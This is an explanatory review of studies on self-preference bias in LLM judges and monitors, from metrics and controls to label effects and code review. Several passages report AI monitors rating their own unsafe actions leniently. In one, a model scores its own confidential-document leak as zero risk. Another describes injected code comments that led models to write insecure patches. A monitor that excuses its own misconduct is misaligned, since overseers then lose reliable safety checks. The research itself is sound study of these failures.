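The judge chooses its own answer 63 times, which makes its bias look stronger than it does in the 40 cases where only one answer is right. In those cases it chooses itself 33 times, and a perfect judge would do so 30 times. Of the 33 choices, 27 (82%) are legitimate. The harmful rate counts only the 10 problems that the judge got wrong and the rival got right. The judge chooses itself on 6 of these, a rate of 60%. A judge can therefore be right most of the times it favours itself and still often fail to recognise its own mistakes.

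In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges and chose their own answers more often. In mathematics, when only one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time. But when only the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

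Harmful rates were generally higher for stronger models, at least in mathematics and general knowledge. Stronger models don't necessarily make more harmful choices overall, because they give fewer wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that harmful rates fell when judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and were lowest for models trained to reason at length. Those models were different versions of the judges, so their training, as well as the extra reasoning, may have lowered their rates.

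Without an answer key, researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" score, which stands for the answer's true quality. Errors in the gold score therefore make the result less reliable.

### Would another model's mistake do as well?

Even the harmful rate may not measure favouritism, because it covers only the problems that the judge failed to solve. A judge that can't solve a problem will often miss a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer.

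Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They then compare how likely the judge is to choose each one over the same right answer:

excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

In the invented example, the judge chose its own wrong answer in 6 of 10 cases. If it would have chosen another model's wrong answer in 5 of those 10 cases, it favours its own by 10 percentage points, not 60.

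The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This average includes reductions of more than 100%, where judges liked their own mistakes less than other models' mistakes. If each reduction is capped at 100%, the average is still about 85%, so such cases don't explain the result. Here are five examples, with "worse" meaning wrong or inferior:

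| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, everyday requests | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The last row uses one of the two collections of news articles from the 2024 study that started this research. With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no self-preference on either collection, and seemed biased against their own inferior summaries. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these results depend on its judgements.

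Some large models still showed a clear excess after the control. On general knowledge, the excess for Qwen models rose at every step in size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. The best models gave few wrong answers, so their samples were small (50 for the largest Qwen), but the pattern is hard to dismiss as noise.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the original effect to uncertainty, because the judges' votes were about as uncertain for their own answers as for the substitutes. The substitution alone shows only that authorship made little difference, since a judge might be guessing or confidently repeating an error that other models also make. The rest of the effect is also open to interpretation, because a judge's own wrong answer may match its mistaken reasoning better than a substitute does. To check this, the researchers used only substitutes with the same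 wrong answer and got similar but less precise results.

With the control applied, reasoning also looks less reliable as a remedy. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the excess for some judges, but seemed to raise it for Qwen models and on general knowledge. Pombal and colleagues also found that more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference when judges checked whether answers followed simple instructions. Reasoning may help a judge find mistakes in any model's work, including its own, which lowers the harmful rate without making the judge more even-handed.

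Some recent results still need this kind of control. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, though both kinds of error were rare, since 97% of all its verdicts were right. The researchers allowed for difficulty by grouping the code according to how accurately all 12 judges assessed it, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But this grouping can't account for blind spots that only GPT-5 has. If GPT-5 overlooked a bug when it wrote the code, it may well overlook the same bug when it reviews the code. Such a blind spot is as dangerous as favouritism for anyone relying on the review, but telling the judge to be impartial is unlikely to fix it.

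### Judges that prefer other models' answers

Not every model prefers its own answers when the alternatives seem equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, and paired answers whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with the ones they were paired with. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models.

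Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

The baseline doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general preferences. A judge that favours long answers and writes the longest ones will choose its own more often than its baseline rate, whether or not it recognises them. One that favours long answers but writes short ones will appear biased against its own work. "Equal quality" also depends on the two scoring models, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. The study is good evidence that models differ in how they treat their own answers, but it offers little evidence of why.

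### Answers from the judge's relatives

Judges can also favour models from their own family, which usually means models that one developer built as part of a series. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four open families on 194 prompts and showed how easily quality can distort the result. The obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen judges favoured their family by 16 points and Yi judges didn't favour theirs at all. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. The solution is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

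| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did 3.4 to 8.4 points better with its own judge, and the advantage was the same for Qwen and Yi. Controlling for human ratings of the answers didn't reduce the effect. But the two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

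Familiarity may explain much of this family preference. The typical perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and 4 for other answers. Including predictability in the statistical model reduced the family preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, because a judge might find an answer more predictable and also think it is better.

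On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, Pombal and colleagues found that the two larger Gemma 3 judges overrated the smallest Gemma by 3 and 4 points out of 100. Four Llama and Qwen judges overrated the same model by 3 to 5 points, so this is weak evidence for the family effect that Pombal and colleagues describe. The evidence that GPT-5 favours itself is stronger. It overrated its own answers by almost 5 points, while no other judge overrated them by more than 2.

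Family preference can also make the substitution test understate a judge's bias. If the judge favours writing from models in its own family and some of the substitute answers come from those models, subtracting the substitutes' scores removes part of the bias the test is meant to find.

### AI writing in general

If judges like familiar text, they might prefer AI writing to human writing. Several results suggest this, but few separate a preference for AI writing from a difference in quality. The judges in the 2024 summary study tended to give human summaries the lowest scores, but nobody checked whether those summaries were as good as the AI ones. The models Sun and colleagues tested preferred GPT-4o's health answers to those of professionals, but so did the human raters. Haverals and Martin found that models had little or no preference for AI text when it carried no label.

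*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyses a much larger set of data, more than 125,000 pairs of papers and peer reviews from three machine-learning conferences. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who used AI rated ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra 0.38 points for AI-assisted papers looks like a preference for AI writing.

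Most of the extra leniency of AI-assisted reviews towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper. It fell to 0.10 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). They conclude that the original difference was spurious. AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones.

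They also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, and its ratings exceeded human ratings by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 for the rest. This difference too could arise without favouritism, because GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would produce the same gaps if human ratings averaged 4.25 for AI-assisted papers and 4.88 for the rest. The difference between the two groups disappeared in samples of only accepted papers.

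The study is good evidence against a large preference for AI-assisted papers, but weak evidence about a small one. When the researchers divided papers by quality, each group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a difference of a tenth of a point. They identified AI use from word frequencies in text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed writing by other models. Most importantly, a person chose the rating in each AI-assisted review, so those ratings don't show what a model would have preferred.

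A cleaner test would have AI and human writers express the same content. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Laurito and colleagues that comes closer to this. In that work, AI assistants choosing between two options consistently preferred the one an LLM had presented. Judges therefore seem to prefer AI text in some settings, but there is no good estimate of how strong this preference is for judges in general.

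### Liking the text and distrusting the label

A judge can prefer AI text when the text is unlabelled but mark it down when it is labelled as AI-written, because the text and the label affect the verdict separately. Familiar phrasing, clear structure or real quality may help the text, while the label often counts against it. The verdict depends on which effect is stronger.

In Haverals and Martin's larger experiment, the AI text won slightly more than half the comparisons without labels, but true labels reduced its share to clearly below half.

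If the judges had recognised the unlabelled text as AI-written and distrusted it for that reason, adding a true label should have changed little. Either they hadn't worked out who wrote it, or they gave their own guess much less weight than an explicit statement. The second possibility matters because a model may be able to identify AI text when asked but not do so while grading.

The two effects can also cancel out. If the true labels had only erased the AI text's narrow lead, the judges would have chosen it exactly half the time and appeared neutral. Swapping the labels would have revealed the label effect, but not the preference for the text.

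## What changes when a judge is told or shown that the work is its own?

Judges usually score work slightly higher when it is described as their own than when it is described as another model's. The difference can be much larger when nobody mentions authorship and the work appears in the judge's earlier reply. A coding agent that checks its patch at the end of a session is in this situation.

### Judging choices instead of prose

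A judge that reads a label on ordinary text may already have recognised the style. Chae and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, removed this cue by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, received the same 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the ingredients depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling).

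The models' selections differed recognisably, even without a writing style to identify them. A simple classifier that guessed a selection's source from the five most similar selections was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The selections therefore contained clues to their source, but the experiment didn't test whether the judges could recognise them.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the others. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Two judges rated their own selections significantly lower, Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and the smaller of two Qwen models by 0.90.

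Chae and colleagues still found an average self-preference of 0.18 points after using a regression to control for how strict each judge was and how strong each selection was. The average fell to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of each model's ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

Excluding such judges is reasonable because the regression can misclassify uniform scoring as favouritism. If a judge gives everything a 6, and its own selections are weak ones that other judges rate at 4, the regression predicts a low score for those selections and counts the 6 as favouritism.

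Individual judges can differ even when the average effect is near zero. Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. The average was again 0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.44), with a standard deviation of 0.41 across judges. Some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down, much as Yang and colleagues found with ordinary answers.

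### A bonus for "yours" or a penalty for "another's"?

Adding a label produced a much clearer result. Each judge scored 40 pairs of selections. Each pair had one selection from the judge and one from another model, and the judge had rated the two about equally without labels. The judge saw one selection at a time, and the first sentence of the prompt labeled that selection as either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model". Every selection appeared under both labels.

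The label "your own" raised scores by 0.57 points for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence, an average of 0.43. The true source changed scores by only 0.02 points, and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. The largest effect is about a third of the scores' standard deviation, so it could easily change the order of two similar selections.

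A judge can raise its scores for work labelled "your own" (inflation) or lower them for work labelled "another language model" (deflation). This table shows both effects by comparing each judge's labelled scores with its unlabelled ones, using the average of the four criteria.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
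| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.28 | 0.43 |

All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled "your own" than when they were labelled "another language model". Six judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, a pattern that Chae and colleagues call symmetric. But in all six the drop was larger than the rise, and across the ten judges it was almost twice as large. DeepSeek and Claude reliably changed their scores only for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5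 only for work labelled as another model's.

These results don't establish that judges mainly punish rivals. The labelled prompts open with a sentence that the unlabelled prompt lacks, and the experiment had no placebo sentence. If any extra sentence lowered scores by 0.07 points, the own-work label would raise scores and the rival label would lower them by the same amount, about 0.21 points. The missing placebo affects the two middle columns but not the gap between the labels, because both labelled prompts have the extra sentence.

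The phrase "another language model" also identifies the work as an AI's, and AI labels lower scores in most of the experiments that compare them with human labels. Some of the deflation may therefore be a general bias against AI work. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would show whether judges mark down everyone else's work or only that of other models.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous. A judge that finds a proposal more novel may also find it less practical, because bold ideas often look hard to carry out, but the study didn't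 test this explanation.

Chae and colleagues take the unlabelled result as evidence against the familiarity theory, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That result is a weak test of a theory about wording, because every selection came from the same 200 sentences. The label result is stronger evidence, because familiarity can't explain why changing the label changes the score of the same selection.

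### When the label is a name

Labels such as "Claude" or "Gemini" also carry each model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for each title and rated all 30 posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models saw the posts without names, with the true names, or with the names rotated in one of two ways.

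Gemini chose its own posts less often when they were labelled as its own. It chose them 45% of the time without labels, 11% when they were labelled Gemini, and 51% when they were labelled Claude. ChatGPT and Claude also avoided posts labelled Gemini. When the labels were accurate, ChatGPT chose Gemini's posts about 1% of the time and Claude never chose them.

Claude's results look more like self-preference, although the good reputation of its name may be enough to explain why it prefers that name. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% under its own name and 18% when they were labelled Gemini. With true labels, the other two judges also chose Claude's posts most often. Claude also chose its own posts more often when they were labelled ChatGPT (54%) than when they had no label. When a judge chooses between three posts and avoids the one labelled Gemini, the other two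 can gain votes even if the judge doesn't favour the names on them.

Saraf and colleagues write that in the first rotation judges consistently favoured the posts they believed were theirs. Their two examples don't support this. In one, Gemini preferred its own posts, which were labelled as Claude's, and in the other, Claude preferred its own posts, which were labelled as ChatGPT's.

Labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by no more than 12 points out of 100, another case in which a forced choice magnified a smaller change in scores. The individual percentages are rough because they come from only ten titles, with no statistical tests. Reputations can also change from one generation of judges to the next, and the newer judges in Popov's experiment reacted only slightly to AI product names.

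### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic often uses Claude models to check transcripts from other Claude models, so it matters in practice whether they judge one another leniently. In 2025 it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it choose between options, one of which was tied to the model itself. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates such tests automatically. The tool ranked four Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's original test, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased.

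Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a later test that is closer to the work of a monitor. The judge reads transcripts in which an AI agent carries out a task and sometimes does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user, and scores how safely the agent behaved. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model, and the result is the difference between the two scores.

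Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. The difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For an early version of Mythos Preview it was below 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero.

The bias appeared again in Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to show the bias clearly, with a difference of 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on this test, so there is at least one gap in the series of results.

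The published figures don't show a steady trend. Anthropic calls a difference of 0.1 clear in one model and differences of up to 0.2 very marginal in others, so "clear" probably refers more to statistical certainty than to size. The April set included transcripts with acceptable behaviour, but the September card describes only transcripts with unacceptable behaviour, so the test may also have changed.

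Anthropic's test of what it calls "self-recognition bias" measures the effect of a label, because the prompt names the author and the judge doesn't have to recognise the writing. Claude's reputation may be part of that effect. According to the April card, the real author was a model of the Haiku class, the smallest kind of Claude, so the label "Claude" was broadly true and the other label was false. If a judge noticed Claude's style behind the false label, it might have discounted the label, and the test would then understate the effect.

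An average difference of 0.1 points could also come from a two-point difference on one transcript in 20, and two points would be enough to hide a serious violation.

### The same patch in a different turn

Khullar and colleagues changed where the work appeared in the conversation instead of naming its author. In one experiment, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

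The baseline put the patch in a user turn of a new conversation, and the "previous turn" format put it in an assistant turn just before the question. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote the patch and its rating in a single reply.

The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. For example, if the correct patches are rated 9 and 8 and the incorrect ones 5 and 3, the judge orders all four pairs correctly and AUROC is 1. If the rating of 5 rises to 8, one pair is tied and AUROC falls to 3.5/4, or about 0.88.

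In the baseline, where the patch came from a user, the judge's AUROC was 0.99, which means it misordered about one pair in 100. When the patch was in the judge's own reply, AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, or about 8 and 11 misordered pairs in 100.

Incorrect patches gained more than correct ones, so the ratings became less useful for telling good patches from bad ones. Adding a point to every rating wouldn't have caused this fall, because it would have left the order unchanged. The upper limit of the scale may partly explain why correct patches gained less, since a patch already rated 9 can hardly rise.

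In a security experiment, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query that attackers could exploit. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the material a model reads change what it does. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had followed the comments and written an insecure patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Because of this selection, the result doesn't show how often unsafe code gets through overall, but it does cover the cases a second check is meant to catch.

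The largest changes occurred in tasks with email and other computer tools. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. All ten models in the study showed self-attribution bias in some settings but not all.

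### Why tests on fixed examples overstate a monitor's reliability

The bias was usually strongest on-policy, when models judged work they had actually produced. Khullar and colleagues tested many judge-writer pairs. They placed each writer's patch in the judge's assistant turn and compared the rating with the baseline. Ratings rose most when the judge and writer were the same model, and often hardly changed when they were different.

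This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that follow-up questions just sound friendlier than requests in a new conversation, since ratings should then rise for every patch, whoever wrote it. A blind spot that the model has as both writer and judge can't explain the difference either, because it would affect the baseline rating of the same patch equally. The judge must be responding to some match between the text and itself, such as phrasing the model is likely to use. Khullar and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, but they suggest that producing an answer may act as a commitment that affects later judgements, as it can in people, and that training models to behave like coherent agents may contribute.

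Testing a follow-up question on fixed examples hides much of the bias, because the monitor didn't produce the actions in its assistant turn. In the patch experiment, AUROC for fixed examples was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn formats. A developer who saw those figures would reasonably conclude that follow-up questions work as well as new conversations and are a little cheaper.

According to the plot's caption, Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches in the fixed-example ratings, while GPT-5 judged its own in the on-policy ratings. The comparison therefore changes the judge as well as the situation. A difference in ability probably doesn't explain the results, because the on-policy baseline was also 0.99.

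Inflated ratings also undermine any threshold set in testing. Suppose a system accepts patches that score at least 7. In tests on fixed examples, incorrect patches' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the system accepts about 5% of them. If self-attribution raises their ratings by 1.5 points after deployment, it accepts about 20%. The tests on fixed examples would not have revealed this fourfold increase, but an on-policy test would have.

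The bias can appear even with fixed examples. In 200 scenarios with phishing emails, fake technical support and other computer hazards, models changed their ratings noticeably even though the researchers had supplied the actions. The results for fixed essays on ethical dilemmas are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, models were more often lenient than strict towards essays presented as their own, but its ranking marks seven of the ten models as self-critical on average.

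Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, not long sessions in which an agent takes many actions. In a long session, the action under review may be far back in the conversation. Nobody has measured whether the bias fades with that distance or grows as the model builds on its earlier work.

### Why did the words "your own" matter in one study and not in the other?

In new conversations, Khullar and colleagues also told each model that an insecure patch was its own, told it that another model had written the patch, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average risk ratings usually stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale, whatever the wording. They conclude that explicitly stating authorship doesn't by itself cause self-attribution bias. But in the KAIST study, a similar statement changed the scores of all ten judges.

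Part of the conflict disappears when the effects are put on the same scale. A 1-to-7 scale spans six points, so a gap of 0.43 is about 7% of the range.

| Work with the two labels | Gap between "own" and "other" | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Story selections | 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Research proposals | 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Insecure patches | Usually under 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 | Under 5% |
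| Agent transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 on a ten-point scale | 1% |

The result for patches rules out a typical effect as large as the one for story selections, but not one as large as the effect for research proposals. Khullar and colleagues compared stated authorship with moving the patch, which caused much larger changes, so a difference of a few tenths seems negligible beside them. Chae and colleagues designed their experiment to detect small differences and collected 4,800 labelled ratings. The claim that explicit labels do little is therefore compatible with the claim that they have a small, consistent effect.

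The tasks probably account for much of the remaining difference. There is no answer key for whether 20 story ingredients deserve a 4 or a 5 for originality, so a label can influence that score more easily than it can influence the verdict on a patch with an identifiable fault, such as letting an attacker read a database. The order of effects in the table fits this explanation, as does the earlier finding that labels affect stories more than factual explanations. But the four tests differ in many other ways, so the order is only suggestive.

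One of those differences is the choice of models. Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while all but two of Chae and colleagues' models came from 2026. The two studies had no models in common. Anthropic's results don't support the possibility that newer models pay more attention to statements about themselves, since some of its older models showed more favouritism than its newer ones.

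The two studies also word the cue differently. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate "your action" or an action generated by another model. Chae and colleagues told the judge that it had earlier chosen the selection from a larger pool as the most useful for writing a story. This describes a deliberate choice and gives a reason for it, which may make the judge more likely to defend the selection than a short "your" in the middle of a question, which is easier to ignore.

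None of these explanations accounts for why, in the code experiments, placing work in an assistant turn had so much more influence than saying who wrote it. A chat model may give the assistant turn more weight because it normally treats such turns as its own past behaviour, whereas a sentence about authorship is only a claim. If the text in that turn also reads like something the model would write, the two cues support each other. They conflict when the turn contains another model's patch, because the style is wrong, or when a label in a new conversation attributes work to the model that doesn't appear in an assistant turn.

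A direct test would cross all three factors on the same models and tasks. Story selections would appear in both user and assistant turns, and patches would carry Chae and colleagues' wording. If the label still raised scores for stories but not for patches, the task would be the main reason for the disagreement. If it raised scores for both, the wording or the age of the models would be the more likely reason.

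### Does more reasoning help?

Two of the studies varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before answering, and they reached different results. In the *Bloom* case study, the model chose between options, such as research abstracts of similar quality, one of which the prompt presented as the model's own. More reasoning reduced self-preference, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings.

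Gupta and colleagues found that the model increasingly noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, but didn't spread its choices more evenly. The tool counts how often the model clearly favours itself, so a refusal improves the result just as a fair decision does, even though the model hasn't become better at comparing the options. Declining is sensible when a judge can hand the case to someone else. In an automated system, it may leave the user without a verdict or exclude the model's option even when that option is the best.

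The case study has other limits. The tool creates new scenarios each time it runs, so it can't vary the label alone. Another Claude model, Opus 4.1, wrote the scenarios and scored the responses. Sonnet 4.5 was almost always the least biased, but the ranking of the other three Claude models changed with the amount of reasoning Opus 4.1 used. Gupta and colleagues also found less self-preference in longer conversations, where the model could take back a biased first answer.

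In the experiment on insecure code, by contrast, giving Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias, though the bias weakened in some cases. Khullar and colleagues suggest that this weakening may occur because the format removes the reasoning that led to the patch, which makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote it.

The difference between the tasks may explain why reasoning helped in only one of them. A prompt that marks an option as the model's own gives it an explicit conflict of interest to reason about. A follow-up question about a patch doesn't mention authorship, so the model can reason at length about the code without considering whether it is being lenient towards its own work.

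## Does the author's identity change code review?

Statements about the author can change a model's verdict on code, but most of the statements researchers have tested also praise or criticise the code itself. No published audit seems to have changed only the name or job title on a pull request and compared a model's verdicts. Researchers recently ran that kind of test on 447 engineers, and the author's rank changed their ratings of identical code, while disclosed AI use did not.

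### What a reviewer sees besides the code

A reviewer usually sees who submitted the change, a title and description, comments in the code, test results and the discussion so far. Much of this is real evidence. The description explains what the code is for, and without it a reviewer may be unable to tell a bug from an intended change. An earlier reviewer's remark that one line fails on an empty list is also useful because the next reviewer can check it, whereas "looks good" is only an opinion.

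The author's track record is legitimate evidence of how likely the code is to have a fault. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that links the acceptance of pull requests to the author's past contributions and project membership, as well as to test results and the size of the change. These links don't prove bias, since experienced contributors may write better patches.

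Job titles and AI labels are weaker clues. A job title covers all of a person's work, including work unlike the patch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one pull request can combine human-written structure, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, a mixture that a single label hides. A missing label is even less informative because some AI use goes undeclared. For that reason, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which identifies AI-written changes by markers such as co-author lines, treats its count of them as a lower bound.

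### Comments that vouch for the code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how superficial features affect judges. The researchers collected human solutions to beginner-level programming contests. For each of five languages, they chose 200 problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed all comments. Six models then reasoned about each solution and called it correct or incorrect, without running it.

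The researchers repeated the test with one change at a time, none of which affected how the program worked. One version had a comment attributing the code to an expert, and another had a comment attributing it to a beginner. Others had the words "correct code", a false description of the task, random variable names or an unused function.

The table shows the average change in accuracy across the five languages, in percentage points, on the solutions that each comment should make harder to judge.

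| Judge | Expert comment, incorrect code | "Correct code" comment, incorrect code | Beginner comment, correct code | False description, correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | −11.0 | −5.2 | −24.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.9 | −8.0 | −14.3 | −25.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.3 | −9.9 | −3.0 | −15.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.2 | −16.8 | −12.4 | −17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.1 | −22.5 | −1.5 | −27.4 |
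| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | −24.5 | −4.1 | −16.3 |

The beginner comment made GPT-4o reject more code, both correct and incorrect. This lowered its accuracy on correct code by 5.2 points and raised it on incorrect code by 6.3, so overall accuracy would have hidden much of the effect.

The expert comment had the weakest effect of the six changes. It changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 points, up or down, compared with 5.6 for the beginner comment, 4.3 for random variable names and 3.1 for an unused function. Only GPT-4o became less accurate on incorrect code in all five languages, so the expert comment may have had no effect on the other judges.

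Even these results don't isolate the effect of the author's rank. The expert comments also guaranteed that the code worked, and nearly all the beginner comments warned that it might not. The judges may have reacted to the warning rather than the author's inexperience. The comment "correct code" mentions no author, yet it moved accuracy by an average of 16 points. Perhaps the judges treated it as a grader's mark and the expert's guarantee as a boast, but the experiment can't show whether they did. It also had no placebo comment.

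### The same program, judged both ways

One of Moon and colleagues' examples concerns a group of N people who travel through five stages, each taking one minute. Each stage can carry only so many people per minute. If the narrowest stage carries c people, the group passes it in ⌈N/c⌉ batches, where the brackets mean rounding up. The first batch arrives after five minutes and the last one ⌈N/c⌉ − 1 minutes later, so the total time is

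⌈N/c⌉ − 1 + 5

If 10 people are travelling and the stage with the lowest capacity carries 3 at a time, they need four batches and the journey takes eight minutes. The program used this calculation, and the judge called it correct.

The researchers then added a comment saying that a novice had written the code and that it might not work. The judge now called the program incorrect and offered ⌈N/c⌉ + 4 as the right formula. This is equivalent to the program's formula, since −1 + 5 is 4.

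The judge made the opposite mistake on another program, which was meant to print the number of power strips someone needs but in some cases printed 0 when the answer was 1. Without a comment, the judge found the error. When a comment credited the program to a recognised authority, the judge wrote that the answer in those cases should be 1, but overlooked the 0 in the code and called the program correct. The judge wrote its reasoning before its verdict both times, so reasoning first doesn't reliably protect a judge from such comments. Moon and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such mistakes happen.

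### Why writing tests didn't remove the bias

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write at least three test cases for each Python problem and use them to check the code. With this step, the false description lowered accuracy on correct code by 3.3 points instead of 10.8, and the beginner comment lowered it by about half a point instead of 3.7.

Under the new method, the positive comment "correct code" at the top still lowered accuracy on incorrect code by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the original method. The new method also lowered accuracy on code without any comment, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

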